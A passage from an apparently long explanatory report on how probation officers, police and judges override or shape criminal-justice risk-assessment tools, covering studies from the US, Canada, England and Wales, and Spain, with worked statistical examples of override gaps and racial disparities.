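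This drop applies only to people whose level had changed, about a tenth of the total, so accuracy for everyone on federal supervision fell by much less. Part of the drop also follows from the sex offence policy. If officers put nearly everyone in a group at the highest level, the level can no longer distinguish between them, even if the caution is well founded. The AUC for sex offence overrides fell from 0.66 to 0.51, which is almost chance. The AUC for discretionary overrides, where officers looked at people one by one, fell only from 0.67 to 0.63, but this still gives no sign that officers' knowledge of individual people improved on the score.

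Studies elsewhere have mostly found the same. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) used records on 40,539 people in Ontario. Officers overrode the risk level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised it. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the unadjusted ones.

However, officers sometimes lower levels more often than they raise them. The 2020 federal study cites work by Guay and Parent on 3,646 people in Canada, where officers lowered the level in 144 cases and raised it in 93. Predictions still became less accurate for the people whose levels were overridden. The federal study also cites a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, in which the loss of accuracy was too small to be statistically significant.

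### When supervision changes the outcome

All these studies judge an override by what happened afterwards, but the override itself affects that outcome. A higher level brings more supervision and treatment, and if these prevent a person from offending, a correct decision to raise the level can look like a mistake.

Suppose 200 people in one probation office have the same low score. An officer learns that 100 of them are in crises that the tool does not cover. Under ordinary supervision, 30 of these 100 would be arrested again within a year, compared with 10 of the other 100. The officer moves the people in crisis to the highest supervision level, and frequent contact and treatment reduce the number arrested again from 30 to 10.

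At the end of the year, both groups have a 10% arrest rate. A researcher with the database would see 100 people at the highest level who were arrested at the same rate as low-risk people, and would conclude that the overrides had made the levels less accurate. The levels would be less accurate as predictions, but the overrides had prevented 20 arrests.

Suppose instead that nobody was in a crisis and all 200 people had a 10% chance of a new arrest. The officer picked 100 of them at random for extra supervision, which had no effect. Both groups would again have an arrest rate of about 10%. The database would look the same whether the officer had correctly identified people in a crisis or had assigned extra supervision that made no difference.

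Cohen and colleagues reject the possibility that effective supervision lowered arrests among the people whom officers moved to a higher level. Their reason is that the overall arrest rate for people with overrides was 15.0% whether they were grouped by original or adjusted level. This doesn't rule out an effect of supervision, because both groupings contain the same people and the same arrests, so the overall rates would match whatever effect supervision had. A useful test would compare the people moved up with similar people who had no override.

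In a matched analysis, they paired 25,180 people who had overrides with people who had similar scores and backgrounds but no override. The odds of a new arrest were about 60% lower with an override. But their model also held the final supervision level constant, so it compared people who had scored low and been moved to the highest level with people who had scored high in the first place. The original scores would predict lower odds for the people who were moved up, whether or not supervision helped them.

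The table from the 2016 study is better evidence because it compares people at the same original level. Supervision could explain those results only if officers had selected riskier people at all three levels and supervision had offset the extra risk almost exactly each time, which is possible but would be rather a coincidence. It seems more likely that most of these overrides neither identified much extra risk nor prevented many arrests. However, more contact can also reveal more offences, so better detection might hide some real benefit.

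The strongest claim that overrides reduce reoffending comes from Georgia. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied people released on parole between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm scored each person from 1 to 10. Scores up to 5 led to standard supervision, 6 to 8 to high supervision, and 9 or 10 to specialised supervision. The inputs listed in the data all come from records, such as age, earlier arrests and years in prison, so an officer who disagreed with a supervision level had little to alter and would mainly have to override it.

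The researchers selected 8,352 people with scores of 5, 6, 8 or 9, next to the two cut-offs. Officers had moved 1,254 of them to stricter supervision and 941 to more lenient supervision. Stricter overrides were associated with a 5.2 to 8.0 percentage point reduction in new arrests within three years, depending on the control variables. Lenient overrides made no detectable difference. Taken at face value, this means that officers' stricter overrides prevented arrests and their lenient ones saved resources.

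The paper describes the assignment of officers to parolees as random. With random assignment, officers who often override and officers who rarely do should start with similar caseloads, so comparing those caseloads would be a good way to estimate cause and effect. But the main analysis compares people with overrides to people without them, using statistical controls, and officers did not choose at random who got an override. Comparing people near a cut-off doesn't solve this, because two people with a score of 5 can differ in ways that led an officer to override for only one of them.

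Assamidanov and Powell argue that any such selection would hide part of the benefit, because officers chose stricter supervision for people they thought were more dangerous. Their figures only partly support this. People whose officers overrode the algorithm to supervise them more strictly averaged 0.49 violent convictions, compared with 0.29 for people whose officers followed it. But the overridden group was also a year older on average and had fewer earlier arrests for felonies, property offences and drugs. The outcome measured was a new arrest for any felony or misdemeanour, and older people with fewer past arrests tend to have fewer new ones. Officers may have chosen people who seemed more dangerous but were less likely to be arrested again for any offence.

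The controls account for the recorded differences, and the estimate stayed negative throughout. However, one set covers activities during supervision, such as drug tests and programme attendance, which may be part of how stricter supervision works. Controlling for them could remove some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. The study makes a benefit plausible, but the size of that benefit is uncertain.

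The Georgia and federal results could both be right. About 61% of the Georgia parolees in the study were arrested again within three years, so there were many more arrests to prevent than among low-risk people on federal supervision. Tripling the number of meetings with people who have a 4% chance of arrest can't prevent many arrests.

### Who gets the overrides

In the 2016 federal data, officers overrode the risk level for 11.1% of white people and 6.4% of Black people. Nearly all of the gap came from policy overrides (8.0% and 3.6%), since discretionary overrides were almost equal (3.1% and 2.8%). The sex offence policy explains much of the gap, as white people made up 35% of the 2020 sample but received 68% of its sex offence overrides.

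These raw rates don't compare people with the same score. Officers overrode low scores more often than high ones, so a group with more low scores would have a higher override rate even if officers treated people with the same score alike. The federal figures therefore neither establish nor rule out selective overrides.

In Georgia the difference was reversed. White parolees made up 42% of the people near a cut-off but only 35% of those whom officers moved to stricter supervision, which means officers moved roughly 17% of Black parolees and 13% of white ones. Violent offences could account for some of this difference. When Assamidanov and Powell considered many characteristics together, they singled out violent offences and being male as predictors of a stricter override, and did not mention race.

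Orton and colleagues also found that override use in Ontario varied with gender, race and the type of offence. In an earlier Canadian study of a related tool, cited in the 2020 federal article, officers overrode the level for 35.1% of people convicted of sex crimes and 15.1% of people convicted of other crimes. A policy that singles out one offence can affect racial groups very differently even if every officer treats similar people alike, and which group is affected more depends on who tends to have that conviction in that place.

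### Too many overrides, or too little judgement

Even if overrides usually make prediction worse, the 2020 federal study recommends using them sparingly rather than banning them. Officers who think a tool has replaced their judgement may ignore the level and supervise people as they see fit, or manipulate the answers to get the level they want. The researchers based this prediction on earlier work and did not measure it, but it fits the survey evidence. A ban would also hide officers' disagreements with the tool, which supervisors can now read. Developers of these tools have suggested that officers override at most 10% of assessments, or even as few as 2% to 3%, but Cohen and colleagues note that nobody has worked out the best rate.

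In England and Wales, inspectors have the opposite worry, that staff rely too much on procedure and use too little confident professional judgement. HM Inspectorate of Probation concluded in its *National findings* (2026) that public protection work in too many cases fell short of what was needed to keep people safe. It attributed the reliance on procedure partly to staff shortages, turnover, inexperience and rapid changes in policy, and criticised performance frameworks that put compliance with process ahead of the quality of the work. Inspectors found that staff were generally trying their best but did not have enough of the "professional curiosity" needed to identify risk, and often lacked good information from other agencies.

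The inspection suggests that completing a form as required is a poor guide to whether its answers are right. An inexperienced officer who is short of time may complete every item by the deadline and accept the level the tool gives, without asking the follow-up question that would have changed an answer. HM Inspectorate of Probation also found that managers' oversight was inconsistent and did not always identify shortcomings in the work. The inspection did not measure overrides or check answers against the facts, so it can't show that more overrides would have protected anyone.

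## Police officers at domestic-abuse calls: how the officer shapes the answers

A police officer at a domestic-abuse call usually has one conversation with a victim in distress, whereas probation officers can revise an assessment over months of supervision. In England and Wales, officers have mostly used the DASH form (Domestic Abuse, Stalking, Harassment and Honour-Based Violence) for that conversation. Chief police officers endorsed it in 2009. The vast majority of forces still used it when Myhill, Hohl and Johnson published *The ‘officer effect’ in risk assessment for domestic abuse* (2023), although the researchers could find no published evaluation from before its launch. The large studies of officers' answers concern DASH, not the newer DARA questionnaire.

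### Twenty-seven questions and a grade

The officer asks the victim the 27 yes/no questions on DASH, at the scene or soon afterwards, and should follow up the answers and write down the details. An officer can often see the answer to the first question, whether the incident caused an injury. Most of the others require judgement, such as whether the victim feels isolated, whether the abuser tries to control everything the victim does, and whether the abuse is getting worse. The abuser's criminal history could be taken from records, but DASH has the officer ask the victim about it.

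The officer then grades the case as standard, medium or high risk. "High" means serious harm could happen at any time, "medium" means serious harm is unlikely unless circumstances change, and "standard" means nothing indicates that serious harm is likely (Turner, Medina and Brown, *Dashing Hopes?*, 2019). In some forces a specialist sets the grade or reviews every case, while in others a specialist checks only some cases.

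DASH is a form of structured professional judgement, not a points system or a machine-learned model, so the officer is free to choose any grade. The charity SafeLives, which sponsors the version that other agencies use, suggests 14 "yes" answers as the threshold for referring a case to the local safety conference. In practice, some police forces have adopted the same threshold, although guidance from chief officers ruled out cut-off scores. The police version has three extra questions about children, which makes 14 easier to reach for victims who have children.

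Forces also differ greatly in what they call high risk. *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites police inspectors' figures from 2014 for 28 forces. Ten forces graded fewer than 10% of their domestic-abuse cases as high-risk, and three graded more than 80%. Differences in the danger victims faced are very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

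### How much the answers depend on the officer

To find out whether officers within one force also differ, Myhill and colleagues obtained every DASH form that a medium-to-large English force completed between March 2018 and April 2021. The 118,512 forms came from nearly 3,080 officers, an average of 38.5 each.

They analysed each question with a random-intercept model, which gives every officer a personal tendency to record "yes". If *p* is the probability that officer *j* records "yes" to a question, the model is:

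ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + uⱼ

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a "yes". β₀ is its value for the median officer, and uⱼ is how far officer *j* is above or below that value. The model assumes these differences follow a normal distribution. An officer with only ten forms might record no "yes" answers by chance, so the model estimates how much officers differ beyond what chance would produce.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses this difference as a share of the total variance. For a yes/no item, the standard formula is:

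ICC = between-officer variance / (between-officer variance + 3.29)

The 3.29 is π²/3, the variance of the logistic distribution. It represents the variation among the cases a single officer handles. If every officer had the same tendency to record "yes", the ICC would be 0.

The table gives the results for 13 of the questions and for the total number of "yes" answers.

| Question | "Yes" answers | ICC |
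| --- | --- | --- |
| Injury in this incident | 13.9% | 0.07 |
| Pregnancy or recent birth | 8.2% | 0.08 |
| Conflict over child contact | 14.7% | 0.08 |
| Abuser's drug, alcohol or mental health problems | 54.8% | 0.11 |
| Victim very frightened | 34.0% | 0.13 |
| Controlling or excessively jealous abuser | 20.1% | 0.17 |
| Strangling, choking, suffocating or drowning | 8.8% | 0.20 |
| Isolation from family and friends | 9.5% | 0.22 |
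| Abuse getting worse | 22.4% | 0.23 |
| Abuser in trouble with the police before | 38.4% | 0.27 |
| Abuser's suicide threats or attempts | 14.8% | 0.28 |
| Sexual abuse | 4.3% | 0.29 |
| Abuser has hurt someone else | 11.0% | 0.32 |
| Total score | 4.4 on average | 0.17 |

By the formula, an ICC of 0.32 means a between-officer variance of about 1.55, or a standard deviation of 1.24 on the log-odds scale. If the median officer records "yes" to the question about harm to others on 11% of forms, an officer one standard deviation below the median would do so on about 3%, and an officer one standard deviation above it on about 30%. Roughly a third of officers would be further from the median than that. The same calculation for injury, with a median of 14%, gives about 9% and 21%.

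The 11% assumed for the median officer is the rate across all forms, which officers with very high rates pull above the median. A median of about 7% would fit the data better, and the two officers would then record "yes" on about 2% and 21% of forms. Under either assumption, the odds of a "yes" are 12 times as high with one officer as with the other.

Interviewers also affect answers in surveys, but most of these effects have an ICC between 0.015 and 0.032 in the review that Myhill and colleagues cite. The injury item has the smallest officer effect on the form, and its ICC is still more than twice the top of that range. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because an ICC based on log-odds is larger than one based on the raw yes/no answers. On the raw scale, the ICC for harm to others would be about 0.15, still nearly five times the top of the survey range.

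Officers differ least on visible facts and plain circumstances. They differ more on subjects that are awkward to raise, such as sexual abuse, and on signs of coercive control, a pattern of domination that may involve little physical violence. Later questions also tended to have higher ICCs (the correlation between ICC and question order was 0.41). Officers may stop early or rush the end of the form, or victims may tire of answering. The data could not distinguish between these explanations, because a recorded "no" could mean that the victim said no, refused to answer or was never asked.

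### Officer, beat and repeat victims

The ICC measures how strongly the answers are associated with the officer who filled in the form. The officer's habits are only one possible reason for that association, and an ICC of 0.32 does not mean that officers altered 32% of the answers.

An officer's beat can also affect the answers. An officer who patrols an area where many abusers have long records will enter more "yes" answers about trouble with the police, however carefully that officer works. The model did not control for area or type of call. *Measuring the unmeasurable* (2017) describes a similar problem with a danger assessment form from Taiwan, on which police gave an average score of 2.30, social workers 2.71 and hospital staff 3.54. The police may have missed things, but hospital staff probably also see worse cases.

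Differences between officers' beats are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. If officers' answers differed only because some attended more dangerous calls, their answers about injury should differ too, but injury has the lowest ICC of all. Beats could explain more of the ICC of 0.27 for trouble with the police, because criminal records can be concentrated in certain neighbourhoods even if injuries are not.

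The data had no identifier to link incidents involving the same victim, and earlier research found that over 40% of the domestic-abuse incidents police attended involved a couple they had met before. If the same officer keeps returning to one couple, the victim's unchanging answers will look like the officer's habit. Myhill and his co-authors expect the missing identifier to have made their estimates too low, which is plausible if different officers attend each time, but less so if neighbourhood officers go back to the same addresses.

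The model also cannot be used to determine which officer is right. An officer who records few "yes" answers may be dismissing what victims disclose, or may be more careful than colleagues who tick "yes" at any hint. The analysis did not compare groups of victims, so it is evidence of inconsistency between officers, but not of bias against a particular group, such as victims from one ethnic group.

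### What researchers saw on shift

In three field projects between 2012 and 2020, researchers spent about 580 hours on shift with police in six forces and carried out 67 in-depth interviews. Their observations show how officers can produce differences like those in the statistical analysis. They cannot explain its figures directly, because none of these forces supplied the forms used in that analysis.

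Some officers filled in the form without asking the questions. One described arguing with the control room about whether an incident was really domestic. When the control room insisted on a DASH form, this officer would complete it from the earlier conversation, without calling the victim back, and try to make it "sound like a low risk". The officer altered the answers deliberately, but to win the argument rather than to harm the victim.

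Habit seems to have been more common. Officers often skipped questions they considered irrelevant, and some entered "no" for them instead of leaving a blank or ticking "not stated". One admitted in an interview that this amounted to guessing the victim's answer. Others asked leading questions, such as "he doesn't control you, does he?" The reply to such a question may be wrong even if the officer records it exactly. Another officer replaced the question about money, which is partly about whether the victim depends on the abuser, with one about whether the man was "skint".

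Officers sometimes failed to record abuse that victims disclosed. One woman answered "yes" to the strangulation question. When the officer asked whether the man had just grabbed her or had squeezed tightly, she confirmed that he had squeezed. The officer recorded "no", then said at a briefing that the man had grabbed her by the throat. The officer also recorded "no" for control, although the woman had said that she did what the man wanted in order to keep the peace.

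This officer may have had a private standard for what counted as strangulation. Another officer openly used his own standard, recording "yes" only for what he judged a definite yes, but he applied it inconsistently. He entered "yes" for threats to kill, although the question requires the victim to believe the threats and she had told him she did not. He entered "no" for controlling behaviour, although he had written in his notes that the abuser monitored her.

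Haste and memory also affected the answers. Officers usually made notes in a pocket notebook and typed up the form later in the shift. The researchers saw many forms that did not match their own memory of what the victim had disclosed.

The wording of the questions caused other problems. One victim answered "no" to the question about stalking and harassment because it contains the word "constantly", and her former partner's behaviour was not constant. But she described at least two worrying incidents, enough to meet the legal test for a course of conduct. The officer recorded her answer without altering it, but the stalking was still missing from the form.

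Skipping a question can also be sensible. An officer interviewing an elderly woman with early dementia, whose son seemed to be having a psychotic episode, left out the one about sexual abuse and wrote on the form that the question was inappropriate. The researcher agreed with that decision. Anyone reading the form later could tell that the question had not been asked, which they could not have done if the officer had just recorded a "no".

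Myhill and colleagues deliberately concentrated on poor practice, though they also saw officers complete thorough, sympathetic assessments, so their observations can't show how common any of these behaviours is. In most of the examples, the abuse was understated, which can have serious consequences. In one case, a neighbour reported a man acting threateningly outside his former partner's house. The officers decided there had been no offence and did not complete a form, although force policy required one. A few weeks later, the woman was badly injured when she jumped from an upstairs window to escape him.

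Officers also adjusted the grade to get help for people. Two officers who thought a case was low-risk graded it as medium so that the family would receive bereavement support. They did not have to change any answers to do this.

### Why a blank should not become a "no"

Unpublished research by Hohl found that forms with mostly missing or withheld answers were more like forms full of "yes" answers than forms full of "no" answers. Some high-risk victims may be too frightened to answer, or may play down the abuse.

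Two other datasets support this. Turner and colleagues kept "not known" as a separate answer when they analysed data from a large metropolitan force. Among couples and former couples, "not known" on the sexual-abuse question was associated with 68% higher odds of later serious harm than "no", after accounting for the other answers in the model. In Greater Manchester, Grogger and colleagues found that missing answers about strangulation, and about whether the abuser had hurt anyone else, also strongly predicted later violence. An officer who enters "no" for an unasked question therefore removes a possible warning sign.

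Blank answers are common. In the metropolitan force, 19% of the otherwise usable forms had "not known" for all 27 questions. In Greater Manchester, about 10% of forms were entirely blank.

Turner and colleagues could compare the answers to one question, whether the abuser had a criminal history, with police records. They found a criminal record for 92% of the "yes" answers, but also for 52% of the "no" answers. The second figure is probably an underestimate, because the records covered only the local area.

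Many of these victims may have answered honestly. Officers ask whether they *know* if the abuser has been in trouble with the police, and a person can live with a man for a year without knowing about his convictions. But policy required officers to run background checks, so a "no" that a check would have corrected counts here as an altered answer, even if the officer wrote down exactly what the victim said. The most likely cause is haste or habit.

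### How well officers predict serious harm

Turner and colleagues tested how well officers' grades predicted later harm by following 41,570 cases involving couples or former couples for a year after the first recorded incident in at least two years. Police recorded a further crime causing serious harm to the victim in 5.6% of cases. Officers had graded only 5.7% of those cases as high-risk, compared with 3.5% of the other cases.

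The officers' grades had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.544, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In Greater Manchester, where Grogger and colleagues counted repeat calls involving violence with injury or a sexual offence, the AUC was 0.515. In 88.8% of the later violent cases, officers had not graded the case as high-risk.

As with probation overrides, a correct high-risk grade looks like a false alarm if the protection it brings prevents an attack. *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) develops a way to adjust for this. Even after the adjustment, officers predicted poorly, and in some cases worse than chance.

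An earlier account of this work, Grogger's slides *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (2024), describes how the researchers estimated the effect of protective services on the risk of serious repeat abuse in each type of case. They then used these estimates to fill in what would probably have happened without protection. Protection reduced the risk by an estimated 0.7 percentage points, which could easily have been chance, so there were few prevented attacks to add back. Criminal charges, by comparison, reduced serious repeat abuse by about 5 percentage points.

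The adjustment depends on the strong assumption that, among cases that look alike in the data, who got protection was effectively random. If officers protected victims in greater danger because of signs they never recorded, protection would look less effective than it was, and the adjustment would give officers too little credit. The researchers had the full questionnaire and detailed police records, which makes the assumption more reasonable but doesn't prove it.

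Grogger also compared the answers that led officers to choose a high grade with those that predicted further serious abuse. A reported threat to kill raised the chance of a high grade by 11.5 percentage points more than it raised the chance of serious repeat abuse. The gap was 9.2 points for threats to the children and 8.4 points for injury. Officers gave no weight to the abuser's alcohol and drug problems, which predicted further abuse and were present in nearly 40% of incidents.

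Grogger and his co-authors favour the explanation that officers rely on mental shortcuts. A threat to kill is vivid and fits the picture of a dangerous man, while drinking is so common at these calls that it no longer stands out. Officers also get little training in risk assessment and rarely learn what happened to the victims whose risk they graded, so they have few chances to correct themselves. But an officer may have good reason to grade a case as high-risk after a threat to kill, even if the statistical risk is only slightly higher, because a victim wrongly graded "standard" could be killed.

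Grogger and colleagues (2026) found that more skilled officers improved their predictions by using information that is not on the questionnaire, while less skilled officers made theirs worse with it. Preliminary analysis by Turner and colleagues suggests that skill also affects the answers. The officers who predicted best had also recorded answers that were more closely related to later harm, perhaps because they were better at talking to victims. If so, part of the officer effect comes from interviewing skill, and a victim who is interviewed badly is also likely to get an inaccurate risk grade.

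### Police records against the questionnaire

If officers weigh the answers badly, a statistical model might make better use of them. For cases involving current or former couples, the table compares officers' grades with models based on the DASH answers and models based mainly on police records.

| Basis of the prediction | AUC, Greater Manchester | AUC, large metropolitan force |
| --- | --- | --- |
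| Officer's grade | 0.515 | 0.569 |
| Model using DASH answers | up to 0.60 | 0.613 |
| Model using mainly police records | up to 0.64 | 0.748 |

The columns are not directly comparable because the two teams defined serious harm differently. The 0.748 comes from *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment* (Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza, 2022), which used one randomly chosen incident per couple. The other two figures in that column come from the 2019 study's check on cases chosen the same way, which is why the officers' AUC is slightly higher than the 0.544 for first incidents.

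In both places the records were more useful than the DASH questionnaire, and adding the questionnaire answers to the records made little difference. The most useful information in the 2022 model was criminal and domestic-abuse history, especially the time since the last incident. The model's accuracy varied between ethnic and socioeconomic groups, but Turner and colleagues found that it predicted better than officers did for every group.

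Much of the improvement from using predictive models instead of officers' judgement came from flagging more cases. In the Greater Manchester test sample, officers failed to flag 1,702 cases that later turned violent, while a random forest using the DASH answers missed 634 and one using criminal histories missed 587. But Grogger and colleagues had set these models to weigh a missed case ten times as heavily as a false alarm, so the models flagged far more people. They also tested models that flagged about as many cases as the officers did. Of the cases that officers did not flag, 11.5% later turned violent, compared with about 11% for the models using DASH answers and slightly less for those using criminal histories. A force could also flag more cases by telling officers to be more cautious, though it would have to pay for the extra protection.

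Poor answers may explain some of the questionnaire's weakness. Turner and colleagues found in preliminary work that a more accurate measure of criminal history significantly improved predictions. This suggests that at least one DASH question asks about something useful but gets unreliable answers, which also weaken any model trained on them. The wording and choice of questions may also be at fault. In the 2019 model, a "yes" about conflict over child contact was associated with lower odds of later serious harm, which is a good reason not to simply count the "yes" answers.

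The comparison also favours the records because researchers can count only the violence that comes to police attention, and couples the police already know may be more likely to appear in their files again. Coercive control often leaves no recorded crime, so a model could score well on this test while missing many victims of such control. The results therefore show only that the recorded answers add little to predictions of violence that police later record, and do not show that officers should stop asking about control.

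### Spain: the system sets the level, and officers can only raise it

Spain gives its police less freedom to set the risk level. In VioGén, officers enter the answers and the system calculates the risk. The current rules are in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which took effect on 30 June 2025 with a new version, VioGén-2. VioGén-2 has four levels (low, medium, high and extreme), and the ministry abolished the old bottom level of "no appreciable risk". Police forces were still joining the system in 2026, when Spain's official gazette published the agreement for Valencia's local force (BOE, *Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad y el Ayuntamiento*, 2026).

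VioGén-2 combines the indicators with a fixed formula, without machine learning, and its cut-offs do not change as cases accumulate. An officer, never the victim, fills in the form, marking each indicator "yes", "no" or "not known". The officer should first compare information from several sources, such as the victim, the suspect, witnesses, relatives and documents. The report that goes to the judge and prosecutor lists the answer to every indicator as well as the final level.

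Under the rules, officers must keep "not known" answers to a minimum. This should help if it leads them to make another phone call. But an officer under time pressure could enter "no" instead, as some English and Welsh officers did with DASH.

Officers may complete the initial form as many times as necessary before they send the case to court, within a limit of 72 hours. The ministry allows this so that they can add information as they find it. An officer could also use the rule to see the risk level, change an answer and check the level again, much as one pretrial officer in Virginia did. The judge would see only the last set of answers, because only the final version goes into the case file.

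Once the system has assigned a level, officers cannot lower it, but they can raise it if they consider this necessary for the victim's protection, based on signs that the indicators do not cover. This prevents officers from openly overruling the system in a way that leaves a victim with less protection. However, an officer who thinks the level is too high can get a lower one only by changing the answers. Officers have some reason to want a lower level, since each level brings compulsory police measures and the caseload is growing. The Observatorio Estatal de Violencia sobre la Mujer's *Mujeres víctimas de violencia en la pareja o expareja con atención policial* counted 101,962 active cases at the end of 2024, 22.3% more than a year earlier. Only 861 were at the high or extreme level. This does not show that Spanish officers alter answers to save work, but the upward-only rule would not stop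 them from doing so.

The Eticas Foundation's audit of the earlier version reported that officers accepted the system's level in about 95% of cases. Critics have taken this as a sign that officers defer to the computer, and some probably do. Others will have thought about the level and agreed with it. The figure also includes any cases in which an officer wanted a lower level but could not choose it, or had already changed an answer to get the level they wanted.

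## Judges: following the score for some defendants and not for others

American judges can usually depart from a risk tool in either direction, whereas Spanish police officers can only raise the risk level that VioGén calculates. Court data often include the score, the recommendation and the decision for each case, so researchers can check whether judges treat people with the same score differently. The published figures on probation officers' overrides mostly don't allow that comparison.

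### Measuring the gap

Selective overrides show up as a gap between two groups' override rates at the same score. Let N₁(s) be the number of people in group 1 who have score *s*. Let H₁(s) be the number of them who got a harsher decision than the tool recommended, and L₁(s) the number who got a more lenient one. With the same counts for group 2, the override gap at score *s* has two parts:

Harsher gap = H₁(s)/N₁(s) − H₂(s)/N₂(s)

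More lenient gap = L₁(s)/N₁(s) − L₂(s)/N₂(s)

Group 1 is worse off if the first figure is positive or the second is negative. An analyst can get a single figure in each direction for a whole court by averaging the gaps at different scores, using the same weights for both groups. If the recommendation also depends on the charge, the analyst should compare people with the same score and the same recommendation.

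The table applies this to the invented tool from the first section, in a county where the tool recommends release for low and medium risk (up to 4 points) and detention for high risk. Each group has 100 people at each score.

| Score | Recommendation | Overrides, group 1 | Overrides, group 2 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Release | 10 harsher | 10 harsher | 0 |
| 4 | Release | 40 harsher | 20 harsher | +20 points |
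| 6 | Detention | 10 more lenient | 30 more lenient | −20 points |

Judges overrode the tool for 60 of the 300 people in each group, so a county that published only each group's total override rate would report no difference between them. But the judges detained 140 people in group 1 and 100 in group 2. If they had always followed the tool, they would have detained 100 in each.

The formula measures a difference in treatment, whatever the reason for it. It also relies on the scores being correct, which they may not be if officers altered answers for one group.

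### Virginia and New York City judges compared with their tools

The study that best fits this pattern is about sentencing in Virginia rather than decisions made before trial. In July 2002 the state's courts adopted a points-based tool for people convicted of nonviolent drug, theft or fraud felonies who faced jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines. It recommended diversion, a milder sentence such as probation, for those who scored below a cut-off.

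*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges diverted only 44% of the people for whom the tool recommended it, but also diverted 16% of those who scored too high. Among low scorers with the same score and guideline sentence, there was no significant difference between Black and white defendants. Among high scorers, Black defendants were about 3 percentage points less likely to be diverted. The measurable racial gap was therefore in decisions to divert people despite high scores, and an audit that checked only whether judges followed diversion recommendations would have missed it. Judges were not solely responsible, because most felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiated the sentence.

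In New York City the gap is in the harsher overrides, and it is much larger. The city's pretrial tool scores people from 0 to 25, and a high score means the person is likely to return to court. Staff of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency interview people shortly before their first hearing and combine the answers with criminal records. The tool then recommends for or against release without conditions, or recommends that the judge consider all options. It is still in use, according to the agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026).

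In *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) examined 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without conditions for 79% of people charged with violent felonies and 77% of those charged with nonviolent felonies. When it did, judges followed the recommendation in 30% of violent felony cases and 51% of nonviolent ones, compared with 83% of misdemeanour cases. Judges were rarely more lenient than the tool. When it recommended against unconditional release in a violent felony case, they agreed 96% of the time.

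The table shows the racial pattern for violent felonies. The last two columns cover only people the tool recommended for release without conditions. Most of the others got supervised release.

| Group | Tool recommended release | Judge released without conditions | Judge set bail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 78% | 26% | 44% |
| Hispanic | 78% | 32% | 39% |
| White | 77% | 43% | 29% |

The tool made nearly identical recommendations for Black and white people, but judges followed them 17 percentage points less often for Black people. Some of this gap reflects differences among the people the tool recommended for release. Everyone who scored 19 or more got the same recommendation, but in violent felony cases judges released 39% of those with the maximum score of 25 and only 17% of those with 19 to 22.

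When Goh and colleagues adjusted for charge, criminal history, housing, borough and other factors, the gap fell to 9 points. This closely approximates the override gap at the same score, but they adjusted for many of the facts behind the score instead of matching people on the score itself. Their charge data were also coarse, with one category combining robbery, sex offences, homicide and kidnapping, so differences in the seriousness of the charges could explain some of the remaining 9 points.

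The 8 points that the adjustment removed still matter. Judges were less likely to release people with earlier warrants, recent convictions or no current address, although the tool had already counted these factors. Federal probation officers similarly raised a person's level because of a drug problem the score already included. A judge who counts a warrant twice for everyone will set bail more often for whichever group has more warrants, even without considering race.

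### Unequal treatment by one judge, or by different judges

Kentucky shows how a gap can arise even if each judge treats all of their own defendants alike. Its pretrial tool assigned points on 12 items, most of them about the defendant's record. From 2011 to 2013, 0 to 5 points was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). Judges saw the level but not the exact score. From June 2011, a new law recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk.

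Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change as a natural experiment covering about 142,000 cases. She measured the change in how often low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail after the law, then subtracted the change for high-risk defendants, who got no new recommendation. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk had avoided money bail at similar rates. Afterwards the rate was 10 points higher for white defendants, and the difference remained among people with identical scores.

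Black defendants also had higher scores on average. If judges had always followed the recommendation, this alone would have made Black defendants 3.3 percentage points less likely to avoid money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

When Albright then let the law's estimated effect vary by judge, the racial difference in that effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, while in a few counties more than 30% were. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, for white and Black defendants alike.

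In an invented example, one judge sees 95 white and 5 Black defendants whom the tool recommends for release, and overrides the tool for 20% of each group. A second judge sees 50 of each and overrides it for 60% of each group. Neither judge treats the two groups differently, but together they override the recommendation for about 34% of white defendants and 56% of Black defendants.

Across Kentucky as a whole, Black defendants are still treated worse than white defendants with the same score. To fix this, the state would have to make its judges more consistent with one another. Telling each judge to treat Black and white defendants alike would not help, because the judges in the example already do. The remaining quarter of the gap could be due to chance or to a small difference in how individual judges treated Black and white defendants.

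Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may feel that a recommendation gives them less political cover, but she lists other possible reasons, such as more experienced judges. The race result comes from her 2024 draft. The abstract and introduction of her later draft, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), omit it and focus on how much recommendations change decisions overall.

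Differences between judges are large elsewhere too. The RAND report *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. A judge's area, age and former occupation helped to predict how often they followed the recommendations, but the judges' observable characteristics left half of the variation unexplained. In New York, judges in the Bronx followed release recommendations in 72% of nonviolent felony cases, compared with 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. The adjusted gap of 9 points accounts for differences between boroughs, but not between judges in the same borough.

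### How judges use a score they are free to ignore

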